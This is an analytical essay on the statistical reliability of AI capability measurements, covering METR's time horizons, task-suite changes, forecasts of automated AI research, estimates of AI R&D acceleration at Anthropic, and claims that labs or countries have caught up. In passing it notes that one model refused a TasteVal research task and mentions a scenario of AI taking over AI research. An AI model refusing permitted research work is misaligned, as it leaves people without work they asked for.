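Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR considers the scores legitimate, since the model also does well on other optimisation problems. Either way, a handful of problems of one type strongly affected how far ahead Opus 4.6 appeared to be. Its measured horizon was more than twice Opus 4.5's on the full suite. On private tasks alone, it would be about one and a half times as long, if Opus 4.5's horizon stayed near five hours.

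Removing public tasks doesn't test whether training on public topics helps. A developer who trained a model on many cybersecurity puzzles could improve its performance on METR's private ones without seeing them. Some of that improvement would be real, and the rest would be narrower than the time horizon suggests. The METR author acknowledges a similar difficulty: developers can train a model on any task a program can score, so it is hard to write automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate performance on ordinary work.

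The critique's point about accuracy is largely right for rankings. If every model has the same slope, a model's best-fitting horizon is the one at which its weighted average predicted success equals its actual weighted pass rate. Longer horizons always predict more successes, so ranking models by horizon produces the same order as ranking them by weighted pass rate on the same tasks. METR found in its March note that this common-slope version predicted results on unseen task families better than any other curve it tried. As a ranking, the chart therefore has roughly the statistical power of a test with 228 tasks, many of them too easy to separate current models. The human times add a unit, which lets a reader compare a model that can do tasks that take people minutes with one that can do tasks that take hours.

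METR doesn't present the chart as a precise ranking. The chart's creator says it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the previous best. For tasks near the crossing, a 20% longer horizon corresponds to a difference of less than three percentage points in success rate. Reliably detecting that difference would take around 2,600 such tasks with one run per model on each, and probably 900 or more even with six runs.

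### What happened when the tasks changed

The same author defends the chart by arguing that the long-run trend is more reliable than any single point, and that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. METR's change of task suite is a good test of both claims. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals, for the seven models in METR's comparison with estimates on both versions of the suite.

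| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| November 2023 version of GPT-4 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
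| March 2023 version of GPT-4 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

The five models from 2025 kept the same order on the new suite, and all their horizons rose, by 23% on average. Individual models differed from that average by about 16%. Much of the change was therefore shared and would cancel in a comparison between models, but not all of it. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times on the new one. The later version of GPT-4 led the earlier version by 57% on the original suite and by almost nothing on the new one.

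Comparing models on the same tasks doesn't cancel the noise between runs. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270, which reduced the ratio between them from 2.4 to 1.6. Neither model's average score changed significantly, so a score difference well within the noise can move a horizon by a third.

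METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so the published intervals can't show how much error two models have in common. Drawing the same tasks for both models in each bootstrap sample, and recording the ratio of their horizons, would give an interval for one model's lead over the other.

The trend held up better, at least over the full period, because an error in one model's horizon has little effect on it. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the new suite, and Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is roughly 6.5 doublings, or one every 150 days. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half or twice the estimate, the doubling time would be about 180 or 130 days, a change of no more than 20%. A line fitted through all the models depends even less on any one of them.

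Over shorter periods, an error is spread across fewer doublings, so it changes the estimated doubling time more. The next table shows METR's doubling times on the two suites and the equivalent growth per year.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times and 3.6 times |
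| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times and 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times and 17 times |

The agreement over the full period is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR didn't retest the three oldest models and used their original estimates in both trends. For the period since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 165 days with the original suite (interval 129 to 211) and 131 days with the new one (107 to 161). These intervals are much narrower, in proportion, than those for single horizons. The new estimate lies within the original interval, but the original estimate lies just outside the new one. Because the suites share most of their tasks, METR doesn't treat the difference as ordinary sampling error and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

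The claim about the trend therefore holds for growth over the six years. It is less secure on whether progress sped up after 2024, because changing the tasks moved the estimate from tenfold to seventeenfold growth a year.

### Other curves and other clocks

The bootstrap repeats METR's method on different selections of tasks, so it can't detect errors in the method itself. METR corrected one such error in March 2026. The fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow and lengthened recent models' estimated horizons by up to about a fifth.

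In its note of that month, METR then tried other reasonable choices, including curves with different shapes, a common slope, and curves that always leave some chance of failure on trivial tasks. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the estimated horizon by up to 35%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

Errors in the task lengths may matter as much. By METR's estimate, 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without timing anyone are within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily have a true length of anywhere from two to 32 hours. The longest recorded lengths are also likely to be overestimates, because tasks often rank among the longest partly through measurement error. This would lengthen the measured horizons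 of the best models.

Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, so METR estimated its effect by adding more. It created 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels, measured how the horizon grew with the noise, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The results for Opus 4.6 are below, along with those for some of the other choices.

| Method | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
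| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard fit, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the confidence interval. Each choice does so alone, but the last row combines two and reaches the bottom of the 5.3-to-66-hour interval. The noise adjustment is very uncertain, as METR stresses. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Still, almost all the alternatives lower the figure, so the upper part of the interval is less believable than its width suggests.

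One correction works in the opposite direction. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If that increase applied to the noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes, Opus 4.6 would be back at about 10 or 11 hours. (METR's reason for excluding failures is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.)

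The same reanalysis, a LessWrong post of 29 November 2026, included the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks when estimating the horizons and the trend. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

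These results are consistent because the trend depends only on the ratios between horizons. If METR's contractors were all 2.3 times slower than the people a reader has in mind, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long and the slope would be unchanged. But the estimated date at which models reached any particular horizon would be off by about five months, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

If errors in the estimated task lengths grow with length, they would distort the trend itself. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Those people would finish sooner, making the hard tasks look too short and recent progress too slow. Overestimating the long tasks would make recent progress look too fast. In its own note, METR credits the economist Tom Cunningham with a related concern that most long tasks have no measured human times,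 so a consistent error in guessing them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. People have completed only five of the 31 longest tasks, which is too few to settle the question.

### Is an hour always worth the same?

Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, replacing the straight line in METR's equation with a spline, a curve that can rise at different rates for different task lengths. The curve has the same shape for every model and cannot fall as tasks get longer.

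Estimated difficulty barely changed with task length between two and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch also makes horizons within it hard to estimate precisely. If a model does about equally well on five-minute and 20-minute tasks, a small change in its success rate can move the 50% crossing a long way. This may help explain the large changes for the two GPT-4 versions, whose horizons on the original suite were 5.4 and 8.5 minutes. GPT-4o's horizon, also in this range, fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes when METR changed only the testing software.

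Their fuller statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, partly shared with its family. Human time predicts that difficulty but doesn't determine it. The statistical model also allows the outcomes of an AI model's repeated attempts at one task to be correlated, since the AI model may be unusually suited to that task for reasons other than its general ability or the task's length. METR's standard fit treats those attempts as independent, though its bootstrap does not.

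Nguyen and Fithian tested the methods on tasks left out of the fit, and their versions predicted the results better overall than METR's. Giving all models a common slope alone improved on METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. They don't dispute the exponential growth in the horizons, which they describe as an empirical pattern that the fit does not assume. But their result implies that frontier models may have gained less ability than the chart suggests in the years when their horizons rose from a few minutes to half an hour.

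The type of work affects the horizon even more than the curve does. METR reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. That difference is far larger than any of the statistical errors, so a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite doesn't imply a similar horizon for office work in general.

### The update of November 2026

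METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The report has appendices on estimating task difficulty and on diagnostics for the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended a month earlier that anyone extending the method to longer tasks publish such diagnostics.

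The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The main results, which Faisal (2026) cites from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, are that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

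A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 days that METR had estimated for the period since 2023 and the 89 days for the period since 2024. It is equivalent to tenfold growth each year. (News reports that give four months as the rate on the original chart are describing the trend since 2023. The chart METR released in March 2025 showed a doubling every seven months.)

The longer tasks address the weakness that led to the 16-hour notice. If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the old suite had no task longer than that. The precision of such an estimate still depends on how many tasks are close to 40 hours and how well METR knows their lengths. Timing several people on a task that lasts weeks is expensive, and an expert's estimate is often wrong by a factor of two or more. If GPT-6 Astra's interval were proportionally as wide as Opus 4.6's, it would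 run from about 18 to 220 hours.

The newest points alone would give a poor estimate of the growth rate. The measured horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 40 hours in September. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to the reported trend. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours, which would mean a doubling every two and a half months, to 66 hours, which would mean that horizons had shrunk. The 12-hour and 40-hour estimates also come from different suites, and the previous change of suite moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

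METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks cover work that automatic checks can't score, but human scoring is slow, which tends to keep samples small. If none of ten designs were useful, for example, a 95% Wilson interval would still allow a true success rate of up to 28%.

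## How forecasts use noisy scores

Forecasters turn a measurement such as a time horizon into a date in four steps. They measure how capable the latest models are, fit a trend to past measurements, choose a threshold that stands for some future ability, and extend the trend until it crosses the threshold. If growth is a steady exponential,

time until the crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

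Suppose the best horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, horizons double every 3.6 months, and the ability in question needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to double 5.6 times, which takes about 20 months, so it reaches 2,000 hours in May 2028.

METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a forecast starting from that measurement alone would have a range of 13 months before counting other errors. The table shows how other changes would move the date in the example.

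| Change to the example | Effect on the crossing date | Would testing more models reduce this error? |
|---|---|---|
| The latest horizon is really 80 or 20 hours | 4 months earlier or later | Yes, if the forecast starts from the fitted line |
| All task lengths are wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 4 months either way | No |
| Horizons double every 89 or 131 days | 4 months earlier or later | Partly |
| Each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before | 4 months earlier or 5 months later | Only over a long period |
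| The threshold is one working month or three working years | 13 months earlier or 6 months later | No |

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Fitting a line through many models' time horizons partly cancels the independent errors in those horizons. If a dozen models are spread evenly over two years and each horizon has an independent standard error of half a doubling, the growth rate has a standard error of 0.25 doublings a year, about 8% of METR's latest rate. With six models over one year, the standard error is 21% of that rate. Halving both the period and the number of models makes the error 2.8 times as large, so a recent speed-up is hard to confirm.

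Errors in the task lengths don't average out across models, because every model took the same tasks. A constant error doesn't change the slope, as ErnestScribbler found, but one that grows with task length does. If every tenfold increase in recorded length were really an eightfold increase, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would be 4.0 months.

The choice of curve matters more the further away the threshold is. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to one of 20 working years takes ten doublings, or 36 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. It takes 23 months if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, and 57 months if each is 10% slower. Current data can hardly distinguish these cases. After two doublings, the accelerating curve is only about 11 days, or a tenth of a doubling, ahead of the steady one, while the standard error for Opus 4.6 is about nine tenths of a doubling.

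### Lucky records

Forecasters often fit trends only to models that set a record at release, because they care about the frontier. A model is more likely to set a record if measurement error raised its score, so record scores are too high on average.

Suppose four developers release models with the same true horizon of 12 hours, and each measurement has an independent error as large as Opus 4.6's. The highest measurement will average about 23 hours, almost twice the true horizon. If all past records were inflated by the same proportion, the fitted line would be too high but its slope would be right.

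METR's errors have grown, though, as models have become too capable for its tasks. If the standard error for the earlier four models was half a doubling, their highest measured horizon would be only about half a doubling too high. If the later group came out a year after them and true horizons doubled every four months, the record horizons would appear to double every three and a half months.

This example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some of the error is shared by all the models and doesn't affect their ranking. If half the variance were shared, the inflation would be about 30% smaller. Forecasters can avoid most of it by including all the models in the fit, by choosing each developer's flagship regardless of its score, or by retesting a record holder on new tasks and using only the second result.

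### Cotra's revision

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised that figure a little because growth might have sped up recently.

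Seven weeks later, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The measurement alone didn't justify so large a change, because METR's trend since 2023 would have predicted about 8 hours for a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and 8 hours is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Todd similarly noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but within its interval, and looked about on trend at 80%.

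Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and gave other reasons for the forecast. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Expecting ten more months of fast progress, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks.

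The count of 14 out of 19 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the same tasks as the horizon and solving a task at least once is a generous standard. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would solve 74% of the tasks, or about 14 out of 19, at least once in six attempts. The four reliable successes are more convincing. The browser and compiler projects are separate evidence, though Cotra notes that such projects are unusually well specified.

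The growth rate affected the forecast at least as much as the new measurement did. After ten months at METR's rate since 2023, 8 hours would become 40 and 12 hours would become 60. Starting from 12 hours, the forecast would pass 100 only at the faster rate since 2024, reaching about 128.

By September the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, already the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. If this time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach around 80 hours by the end of December. That is much closer to Cotra's March forecast than to the January one, although METR has since changed its tasks. Cotra was right to raise the forecast substantially, and most of the increase would have been justified without the Opus 4.6 result.

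### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its forecasting model originally used METR's horizons to estimate the arrival date of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 during that quarter.

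One setting in the forecasting model controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. A main contributor to METR's method says that changing this setting alone can move the automated coder's predicted arrival between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

Horizon doublings may get easier. Cotra points out that a month-long project usually divides into smaller pieces more cleanly than a one-day task does, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length by splitting them up. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. We can't settle this from the horizons measured so far, since few of METR's tasks were long enough to divide this way.

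By August, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were dissatisfied with horizons, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the method's weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far growth will speed up.

They added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the uplift method, which extrapolates the amount by which this factor exceeds 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5, and doubling that excess would make them twice as fast. This method avoids the problem of long tasks, but it still requires a measured level, a growth rate and a threshold.

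In November the dates moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The update used several methods:

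| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the latest estimate of AI's effect on progress | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of automation levels reported by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
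| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent. The December 2027 date, for example, depends on the accuracy of the staff's reports in the last row. If those reports overstate the speed-up, both dates are too early.

The biggest reason for the update was a METR report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

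Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as exact. The 1.7 comes from raising an overall acceleration of 2 to the power of 0.8, but METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 or 3, which would give 1.2 or 2.4 instead. The project has another version of the calculation that gives later dates. At 1.2, AI would be having no more effect in November than that version assumes for May.

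A forecaster who trusted the August model would normally settle between its prediction and the new estimate. If the model had centred on 1.3, with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and METR's range were a 95% interval, combining the two would give about 1.5. Lifland and colleagues think the surprise shows that the model itself was wrong, which would justify a larger update, but they reached no firm conclusion about where the error lay.

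### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in pace?

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's published estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

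Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. This range is wider than the interval. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimate compares two slopes, so it also depends on the index being evenly spaced. If points are easier to gain at the top of the scale than lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration, and adding more models or questions won't correct this.

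A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single leap with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz argues that it also rules out the single leap. The distinction matters for forecasts because a leap worth one year of progress brings every future date forward by a year, whereas a doubled pace halves the remaining time.

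METR had stronger evidence than the index, but readers can't evaluate it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

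The error grows when forecasters use the estimate to calculate something else. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if the pace of overall progress has doubled. Progress depends on better algorithms and more computing power, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these two equal importance, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.

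Squaring the speed-up in algorithms to estimate labour productivity doubles the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. If the speed-up is between 1.3 and 3, labour could be 1.7 to 9 times as productive. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, and notes that Anthropic's staff report about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are very rough.

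Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra interprets the METR report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the index alone can't show whether the company is above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it "plausible" that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

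### A three-month doubling from eight tasks

Several forecasts depend on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this ability with eight AI research tasks. The model under test designs the experiments, and a separate coding agent carries them out. Each attempt has 40 hours of compute on one GPU. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions.

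Jaffe and Sherburn's main result is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the best expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. They tested 20 models six times on each task. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Multipliers doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that (interval 6.6 to 54).

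The interval for Opus 5.5 is probably too narrow. Results often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and Opus 5.5 has results on only seven because it refused one. A bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty with so few tasks. A standard small-sample correction would widen the interval by about a third on a logarithmic scale, to roughly 0.9 to 5.5, which includes a tie with the experts. However, the comparison favors the humans, because the baseline is the best human attempt on each task while the model's result is an average over six runs.

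Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's multiplier, since a task that favours one model tends to favour the others. They also chose the date of the speed-up again in every resample, so the interval allows for uncertainty about when growth changed. They fitted the trend only to frontier models, which excluded just three of the 20, so records set by luck probably had little effect.

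The scoring method made a larger difference. If the researchers compare only final scores and ignore computing time, the same runs show a doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period and no significant acceleration. Both results can be true because scores usually rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score much sooner. Forecasters have to choose one of these trends, and more tasks wouldn't show which one better predicts progress in a real laboratory.

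The paper also uses its result in the AI Futures Model. Since December, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index, while Kokotajlo's August settings imply a doubling about every 8 points. Substituting 4.6 for 8 moves the model's median arrival date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raises the chance of it arriving before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

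The 95% interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8. This includes the old value of 8, so the results from the eight tasks are compatible with no change to the forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn call the new dates naive extrapolations, which also assume that taste grows as fast in large-scale research as on tasks that need one processor.

### Benchmarks and real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of this kind with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. Naam converts models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons at 80% success. For the same models, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying horizons in real work of about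 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. This is a strong objection to reading a horizon as the length of job someone can hand to an AI.

A benchmark can overstate ability by a constant factor and still measure growth correctly, so overstatement is a weaker objection to the growth rate than to the horizon lengths themselves. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons in real work also double every 3.6 months, they will reach any given length about 18 months after the benchmark horizons do. A factor of 133 would make the delay about 25 months.

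Jaffe and Sherburn tested this idea in TasteVal by withholding the scoring rule on four tasks, so that models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell to 49% of its usual value, and the older Opus 4.5's fell to 40%. The drops are similar, as expected if only the level of the usual scores were wrong, and not their growth rate. But with four tasks, the intervals are wide (19% to 104% for Opus 5 and 13% to 110% for Opus 4.5), so the growth rates could still differ considerably.

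Naam also disputes the growth rate, arguing that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. If this slower growth continues, it matters more than the gap in level. Going from 12 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.7 doublings, which is about three years if each doubling takes 3.6 months and nearly six if each takes seven.

Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate. At METR's pace, the horizon should have grown by 1.1 doublings between June and October. If the figures for those months each had a standard error of half a doubling, the change between them would have a standard error of 0.7 doublings. Company records may be much more precise, since they can cover many tasks. But employees may also give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

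### What larger samples would settle

More tasks would most improve estimates of the level of ability and of growth over short periods. Narrowing an interval from 3.6 doublings to one takes about 13 times as many tasks of the right length. METR's earlier suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it would have needed around 400.

The difference between TasteVal's estimate and the AI Futures Model's would be cheaper to resolve. With about 21 tasks, 13 more than it has now, TasteVal would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a doubling every 4.6 index points from one every 8. Human baselines for the 13 new tasks would cost about $360,000, at the paper's average of three experts per task and $9,123 per expert attempt.

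Addressing Naam's objection would require tasks from a different source. An evaluator could draw jobs at random from the work that a company's employees do, time people on them, and give the same jobs to each new generation of models. This would measure both the level and the growth rate of model performance on real work. Because the jobs would stay fixed, changes in what employees delegate would not distort the trend.

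No sample of today's tasks can show what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether the tenth doubling of that horizon from now will be quicker than the first. Forecasters can make the first question easier by defining the milestone by something they can observe directly, such as how much faster engineers work. For the second, they can publish the forecast date under each plausible growth curve, so that readers can see how much the date depends on the curve and how much on the scores.

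## Claims that a lab or country has caught up, and their use in policy

A model that trails by a statistically insignificant margin hasn't necessarily caught up. On a 41-problem test, a true gap of 10 points produces a significant result only about a quarter of the time. An evaluator who treated every insignificant gap as a tie would therefore usually declare the two models level, and would do so even more often on a smaller test.

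### Showing that two models are equal

An equivalence test can show that two models differ by less than a margin fixed in advance, though no test can prove that they are exactly equal. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests. One must rule out that the first model is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. With each test run at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin.

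On a 41-problem benchmark, if the per-problem score differences between two models have a standard deviation (σ_D) of 0.5, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their average scores extends 13 points each way. Even if the two models tie exactly, the result does not rule out a true difference of 10 points.

If two models are equally good, an equivalence test needs (2.93 × σ_D / margin)² problems to have 80% power. Showing that they are within 5 points of each other takes about 860 problems, and within 10 points about 215. If one model is actually 2 points better, showing that they are within 5 points takes about 1,700 problems, because the true gap leaves only 3 points of the 5-point margin.

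"Caught up" usually means only that the follower is no longer behind by more than the margin. This weaker claim needs just one of the two tests, and a 5-point margin requires about 620 problems.

| Problems | Smallest margin for "equal" | Smallest margin for "not behind" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 points | 23 points |
| 41 | 23 points | 19 points |
| 66 | 18 points | 15 points |
| 300 | 8 points | 7 points |
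| 1,000 | 5 points | 4 points |

At these test sizes, the margins within which two models can be shown to be equal are almost the same as the minimum detectable gaps. A test too small to establish a lead of a given size is therefore also too small to rule one out.

Saturated tests are an exception, because σ_D, the standard deviation of the per-problem score difference, shrinks when both models solve nearly everything. If two models each solve 98% of problems, σ_D is at most about 0.2, and 41 problems can establish equality to within 9 points. But this shows only that both models can solve problems of that difficulty, and they may still differ widely on harder ones.

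### From a score gap to a lag in months

Officials and journalists usually give the gap between countries in months. To calculate it, an analyst takes the follower's score and finds when the leader first reached it. The leader rarely has a model with exactly that score, though. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to handle this: counting from the leader's model with the nearest higher score, counting from the one with the nearest lower score, or fitting smooth lines to both groups and measuring the distance between them. The first tends to make the lag too short and the second too long, so scaling01 prefers the fitted lines.

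The estimated lag of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 behind the frontier depends on how it is measured. The model came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, has 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out 8.4 months after GPT-5 and 5.0 months after Gemini 3 Pro, the first leading model with a higher score. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading models would have reached 151.6 in mid-September 2025, about seven months before Kimi K2.6 was released.

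An interval for the lag has to allow for error in the index. A reasonable rough 90% interval for the gap between two models is 2.3 points either way. This margin comes from the difference between two of Epoch's calculations, described below. The table measures the lag from the first leading model to exceed each score.

| Assumed score of Kimi K2.6 | First leader above it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
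| 149.3 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| 153.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |

The interval is lopsided because leading models come out at irregular times. Three months passed between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a small error in that range moves the lag by more than three months. If progress followed a smooth trend, the same margin of error would give a lag of seven months, plus or minus two.

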